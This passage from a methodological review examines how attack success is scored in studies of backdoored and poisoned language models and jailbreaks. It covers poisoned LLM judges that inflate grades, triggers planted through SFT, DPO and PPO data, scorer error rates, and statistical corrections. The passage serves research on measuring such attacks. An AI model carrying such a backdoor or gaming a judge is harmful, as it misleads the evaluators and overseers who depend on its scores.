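The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The body of the paper gives 82.9% in one place and 83.9% in another, and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the second figure. The detailed results give 45.03% before poisoning and 82.87% after it, so poisoning added about 38 percentage points. The 45% is puzzling because the unpoisoned judge was 92.72% accurate on ordinary data and shouldn't miss nearly half of all toxic prompts. Tong and colleagues elsewhere define attack success as the share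 of all cases that get the attacker's preferred verdict, including cases that deserve it. If that definition applies here and the 45% consisted entirely of harmless prompts, correctly passed, the poisoned judge would still have let through about 69% of the toxic ones, making it useless against this attacker.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, since the judge's accuracy on clean data was 92.74% after poisoning, practically the same as before. Comparing the judge's grades with those of an outside judge is a better test. In another experiment, Tong and colleagues poisoned a judge that grades answers from 1 to 5. Its average grade for the attacker's model rose from 1.51 to 4.90, while GPT-4o-mini gave the same model an average of 1.61. The attacker in that experiment had full control over the training data. An attacker who could only plant text on websites raised the average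 from 1.31 to 2.33 with a rare word as the trigger, and not at all with subtler triggers.

Nothing in the poisoning studies discussed here suggests that their scorers were compromised. Researchers who stage an attack can train a scorer on the original labels, because they flipped the labels themselves. A developer who suspects a real attack has no list of flipped labels and may have no clean data. If the developer investigates by training a new reward model on the same preferences, that model could inherit the backdoor and score the harmful replies highly. Tong and colleagues found a promising repair in averaging the weights of two judges built from the same base model. In the experiment with full control, this cut the share of top grades from 93.8% to zero, but it did not remove the smaller inflation from website text.

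### What independence requires

The final scorer should have had no part in making the attack. This excludes any model that selected or wrote poisoned data, supplied the training reward, or was used to pick the best of several training runs. Following this rule need not be expensive. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, a small Llama 3 model judged a pool of roughly 24,000 candidate triggers for hostility towards a named target. The researchers used a Claude-based judge, which would have cost too much to run on the whole pool, only for the headline attack success rates. Because both judges measured the same quality, the Claude-based judge's scores could be used to check the Llama model's.

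Two scorers with different names may not be independent. Classifiers from different organisations may both have been trained on Jigsaw's comments, and two reward models may share a base model. A study should therefore report its scorer's training data and base model as well as its name.

Researchers can also test for shared errors if people label a sample of the study's own replies. Suppose people judge 200 replies harmful, and the selecting classifier and the final scorer each miss 30 of them. If their errors were independent, they would have about four or five misses in common ($30\times30/200=4.5$). If they have 20 in common, they are failing for the same reasons, and the second scorer adds little. Harmless replies need a separate count, because scorers may share false alarms but not misses.

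A poisoned scorer can look independent on ordinary text, so researchers need a different test for it. If they know the trigger, they can insert it into replies that people have already judged harmful and see whether the scores change. If they don't, the best protection is to use a judge with a different training history and have people read some of the replies. The scorer also has to be accurate, since one that guessed at random would be independent of every attack but detect none of them.

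## Would another scorer have given a different verdict?

Sanderson and colleagues judged their poisoned models by reading the replies and by scoring them with a clean reward model. Each model answered 250 harmful requests with and without the trigger. The researchers counted a reply as a successful attack if the model complied with the request, and as a failure if the model refused or the reply made no sense.

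The two measures agree on the main results. After clean DPO or PPO brought the success rate close to zero, the rewards for triggered and untriggered replies overlapped. When poison at both stages revived the backdoor, they moved apart.

In the PPO pipeline, the reward model gave triggered replies lower scores when the SFT data contained more poison. The success rate could not show this change because it only counts compliant replies, so "I'm here to help with that request" is a success whether or not instructions follow. Sanderson and colleagues report that clean reward models tend to give lower scores to more detailed harmful answers, but they did not have people grade the detail. The main chart's caption attributes the drop in scores with more poison to the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, but the text describes that model as entirely resistant to the attack, so the caption is probably wrong.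 A separate chart for Llama 3 8B shows the same pattern.

In another test by Sanderson and colleagues, two attackers used different triggers on Llama 3 8B. One poisoned 1% of the refusal examples in the SFT data, and the other poisoned 1% of the preference pairs for DPO. The DPO trigger lowered the average reward from 1.14 to −5.23, while the SFT trigger lowered it only to 0.44. Any reasonable scorer would probably detect the effect of the DPO trigger, but the SFT result is ambiguous. If complying lowers a reply's reward by about 6.4 points, as the DPO result suggests, the drop of 0.70 could mean that 11 replies in 100 complied or that all 100 refused a little less firmly. A count of harmful replies would have settled this, but Sanderson and colleagues give only rewards for this test.

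The rewards are also hard to compare between models, because each of the four models in the study has its own scorer, built from the same base model and with its own scale. A wider gap for Llama than for Qwen doesn't mean Llama's replies were worse. Scoring all the replies with one reward model would have allowed that comparison.

Success rates from manual inspection don't have this problem, provided the readers apply the same standard throughout. Sanderson and colleagues don't report how many people read the replies, how often they agreed, or whether they could see the trigger. These omissions hardly matter for a rise from near zero to 100%, but they matter more for the claim that an attacker does better by splitting the poison between SFT and DPO. The split attack reached 100% and the DPO-only attack 92.8%, a difference of 18 replies out of 250. A reader who knew which attack had produced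 each reply might have judged a few borderline replies differently.

### The same replies under different scorers

Jailbreak researchers have compared scorers more systematically than poisoning researchers have. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) collected 1,361 replies that four models gave to harmful requests under 17 jailbreaks. Five people rated each reply, and their median rating, rescaled to 0–1, served as the reference. The table shows how far each scorer's average was from the human average, and how closely its ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking (a correlation of 1 is a perfect match).

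| Scorer | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| String matching (no refusal phrase) | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating from 1 to 5 | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.02 | 0.90 |

String matching did worse than a random ranking would on average. Souly and colleagues' explanation is that the jailbreaks that best suppress refusals also tend to make a model less capable. They tested this on a model without safety training, which answers harmful requests anyway, and on ordinary exam questions put to GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers. A scorer that looks only for refusals therefore gives its highest scores to attacks that produce many compliant but useless answers.

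A backdoor trigger leaves the request readable, so it may damage the answer less than a jailbreak that rewrites the request in code. Rando and Tramèr's "Sure thing!" replies are still the same kind of empty success. The prompted StrongREJECT scorer is an LLM judge, a general language model that grades replies according to written instructions. It combines three marks:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

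A reply of "Sure thing!" is not a refusal, but it would score close to zero if the judge rated it neither specific nor convincing. The same reply would count as a full success under Sanderson and colleagues' criterion.

The GPT-4 rating in the table is similar to the one Pathmanathan and colleagues used for their DPO models. An average error of 0.21 is about 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This error may partly explain why their models averaged about 2 even when the reward gap showed almost no backdoor.

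Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight scorers to identical replies from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The first author labelled the 1,040 replies to GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string to the prompt, and judged 48 of them successful. These are the errors of four scorers, measured against that one person's labels:

| Scorer | Successes missed, of 48 | Failures counted as successes, of 992 | Resulting success rate |
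|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

The human labels give a rate of 4.6%. Of the four scorers, the moderation endpoint comes closest to that rate, but it flagged only 13 of the 48 successes, and most of its flags were wrong. A plausible overall rate is therefore poor evidence that a scorer works. A GPT-4o judge whose prompt stated criteria for harm and asked for a yes or no matched the human labels best on individual replies.

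Under all eight scorers, an attack that removes a model's internal signal for refusing looked stronger than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Whether Llama 2 or Llama 3 looked safer depended on the scorer. The human labels show little difference (4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3), but the HarmBench classifier gives Llama 3 a lower rate (4.4% and 1.9%) and the moderation endpoint gives it a higher one (3.5% and 7.7%).

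Some of these differences come from disagreement about what counts as harm. For requests about weapons or hacking, Wan and colleagues counted any reply that gave steps as harmful, even if the steps wouldn't work, but they counted fake news only if it was plausible enough to do damage. Most of the HarmBench classifier's misses on Llama 3 were replies to misinformation requests. Other errors are harder to excuse. The moderation endpoint scores only the reply, and most of its false alarms on Llama 3 were refusals, many of which mentioned the bomb or weapon in the request.

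The choice of cut-off also affected the results. One judge rated replies from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when ratings of 3 or higher counted as successes but 1.3% when only the top rating did. Few papers in this field justify such choices. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

### Why accuracy figures disagree

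Audits of the same kinds of scorers have reported accuracy anywhere from above 90% to little better than chance. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scorers on two human-labelled collections. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and checks whether the reply answers each one, did best. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of replies in the first collection and 95.2% in the second. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier came next. The developers of JADES built the first collection, so its lead there may partly reflect a definition of success shared by the scorer and the labels, but it also led on the second.

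The near-chance results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* come from replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. The results of a third audit, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), fall in between. It oversampled replies on which automatic judges disagreed. Where the human verdict was clear, GPT-4o matched it on 103 of 132 replies and Llama Guard on 102. The three results are compatible because a scorer does well on a sample full of plain refusals and badly on a sample of hard cases. None of these figures can be carried over to a poisoning study with a different mix of replies.

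Accuracy also looks better when successes are rare. In Mu's second collection, people judged 73 of 330 replies successful. The judge from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, classified 85.5% of the replies correctly, but a scorer that never flagged anything would have classified about 78% correctly. The judge's other reported figures imply that it flagged about 85 replies, 30 of them wrongly. To interpret a success rate, readers need to know separately how often the scorer wrongly flags a reply and how often it misses a success.

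### Correcting a yes-or-no scorer

If a scorer's error rates are known, a simple formula removes their effect on the success rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation for LLM judges. Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful replies, $s$ the scorer's sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. The flagged replies are the harmful ones that the scorer catches plus the harmless ones that it wrongly flags, so the observed share is

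$$p=s\,\theta+(1-c)(1-\theta)$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

Suppose a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 30% of replies when the trigger is present and 8% when it is absent (invented figures). The first two rows of the table apply the formula. The third row assumes that the trigger also changes the style of the replies and that this lowers the specificity to 0.80. Stories with such a change in style misled the classifiers that Eiras and colleagues tested.

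| Replies | Observed | Specificity | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| With trigger | 30% | 0.95 | 33.3% |
| Without trigger | 8% | 0.95 | 4.0% |
| With trigger, more false alarms | 30% | 0.80 | 16.7% |

The observed effect of the trigger is 22 percentage points. If the scorer's error rates are the same in both conditions, the true effect is 29.3 points and the study understated the attack. If the scorer raises more false alarms on triggered replies, the true effect is only 12.7 points and the study overstated it. Both cases produce the same observed figures, so those figures can't show which one applies.

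*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are right). This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful replies that the judge missed. In the first row it would give 26.7% instead of 33.3%. Precision also depends on how common harm is. The same scorer, with the same error rates, has a precision of 89% with the trigger and 40% without it, so a value measured in one condition would be badly wrong in the other.

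### What a hand-labelled sample has to contain

The error rates have to come from people. Researchers can draw a random sample of triggered replies and another of untriggered ones, have people label both, and compare the labels with the scorer's verdicts in each sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to carry the uncertainty of the labels into the result. If the scorer rates $n$ replies, and the sample contains $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless ones, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

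$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0}+\theta^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

The first term comes from the limited number of test replies, and the other two come from the limited number of labels. All three terms grow quickly as the scorer gets weaker, because the denominator shrinks as $s+c-1$ approaches zero.

Suppose the scorer in the example rates 500 replies in each condition, and people label another 200 random replies in each. The table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the corrected score and for the human labels alone.

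| Replies | True share | Margin, corrected scorer | Margin, labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With trigger | 33.3% | ±7.6 | ±6.5 |
| Without trigger | 4.0% | ±5.3 | ±2.7 |
| With trigger, more false alarms | 16.7% | ±11.4 | ±5.2 |

The 200 labels alone give a more precise answer in every row. In the case with more false alarms, the corrected effect of 12.7 points has a margin of 12.6, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. The labels alone give a margin of 5.8. Lee and colleagues work out when an automatic judge is worth using in such a case. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even when half the replies are harmful and unlimited automatic scoring is free. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though a judge did on an easier benchmark.

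A researcher who has human labels should therefore report them directly, at least for the main comparison. The researcher can also combine them with the scorer's output. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes PPI++, which starts from the share of the sample that people judged harmful and adjusts it using the difference between the scorer's rates on the full test set and on the sample, giving little weight to a poor scorer. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was more dependable than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the scorer was weak.

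Each condition needs its own sample because error rates measured in one may not hold in the other. Fiedler shows that any such mismatch biases the comparison, that the bias grows as $s+c-1$ shrinks, and that it can reverse the result. In one case with real data, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

Figures from Wan and colleagues allow a similar test for harm. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 labelled successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3. Correcting both models' observed rates with the classifier's overall error rates would raise them from 4.4% and 1.9% to 6.9% and 2.4%. The human labels put the rates at 4.2% and 5.0%, so the correction would nearly double a gap that was already in the wrong direction. A study that compares a clean model with a poisoned one could make the same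 mistake.

Claims that an attack is stealthy often rest on a measured rate of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-service-style transaction agents, points out that a judge's report of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless human labels show how much the judge misses. Suppose a scorer flags none of 250 untriggered replies, so that the share it would flag in the long run is probably below 1.2%. If labels show that the scorer catches 80% of harmful replies, the true share of harmful replies is probably below 1.5%, but if it catches only 20%, the share could be as high as 6%.

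This also makes sensitivity on untriggered replies hard to measure. If 4% of them were harmful, a random sample of 200 would contain only about eight harmful replies. Labelling every flagged reply and a random sample of the unflagged ones would find more of the harmful replies that the scorer caught, but the researcher would then need to weight each group by its real size. Harmful replies that the scorer missed would still be scarce.

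### Hand checks in recent attack studies

Some recent backdoor studies check their judges, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did with PaLM 2. For one attack in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), people agreed with the automatic verdict on 577 of 600 replies. The judge missed 20 successes and wrongly counted three, so the true success rate in the sample was nearly 3 percentage points higher than the judge's figure. The check covered only replies from the poisoned model, so the judge's errors on the clean replies used for comparison are unknown.

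*The Invitation Trap* (2026) had human evaluators label a random tenth of its logs blind and settle disagreements by majority vote. The evaluators were the study's own authors, which makes the blinding more important.

A judge can agree with human reviewers on most records and still err in one direction. *SynChain* (2026), which attacks AI agents that operate computers, had people check 100 records without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 96, and in the other four the judge had wrongly reported a success. A significance test gave $p=0.125$, which the paper takes as no evidence of systematic disagreement. But with only four disagreements, this test cannot give a value below 0.125, even if all four are in the same direction, so the sample was too small to rule out a modest bias.

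### Checks that could overturn a result

Some requests draw harmful replies from any model, so using the same prompts in both conditions removes one source of doubt. The useful comparison is between the number of prompts on which only the triggered reply is harmful and the number on which only the untriggered reply is. If the two numbers are similar, the trigger has no clear effect, however many harmful replies there are in total. Margins of error should also account for the pairing, which a poisoning study would do by resampling prompts together with both of their replies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did something similar for a different task when it resampled whole papers, with all their comments, to find the margin of error for a corrected rate.

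Blind labelling would most affect results that depend on borderline replies. Before people read the replies, a researcher can remove the trigger from the prompts, shuffle the two conditions together and mix in replies from a clean model. If the attack's advantage shrinks under blinding, part of the original advantage came from the readers' expectations. The style of some replies will reveal their condition, so it also helps to ask readers to guess it.

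A second scorer is most informative when the study reports where the two disagree. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), a study of a defence, a DeepSeek-based judge rechecked 400 replies that Llama Guard had scored. The two agreed on 90.25%, mostly because both labelled the same 325 replies safe. Of the 62 replies that Llama Guard labelled unsafe, the second judge labelled 26 safe. Llama Guard's labels also showed the defence turning an unsafe reply into a safe one on 252 requests. The second judge confirmed only 146 of these, mainly because it applied a stricter standard for labelling the original reply unsafe. A poisoning result could shrink in the same way if a second judge rejected many of the supposed successes.

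Scorers can agree and still be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on replies to a request and were mostly wrong, and averaging their scores did not solve the problem. Three of the four judges were each right only 17% to 30% of the time on replies that all the other judges had misjudged, compared with 51% to 59% overall. People therefore need to read some of the replies on which the scorers agree.

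Examining the full score distributions can reverse a verdict based on a cut-off or an average. For the two-attacker test, the distributions would show whether the SFT trigger made a few of Llama's replies much worse or all of them slightly worse.

If researchers publish the replies, other people can make all of these checks later, with scorers that don't exist yet. Wan and colleagues plan to release theirs with every scorer's verdict and the human labels. If the replies contain dangerous instructions, researchers can restrict access to them and still publish the scores, the labels and the exact version of the scorer.
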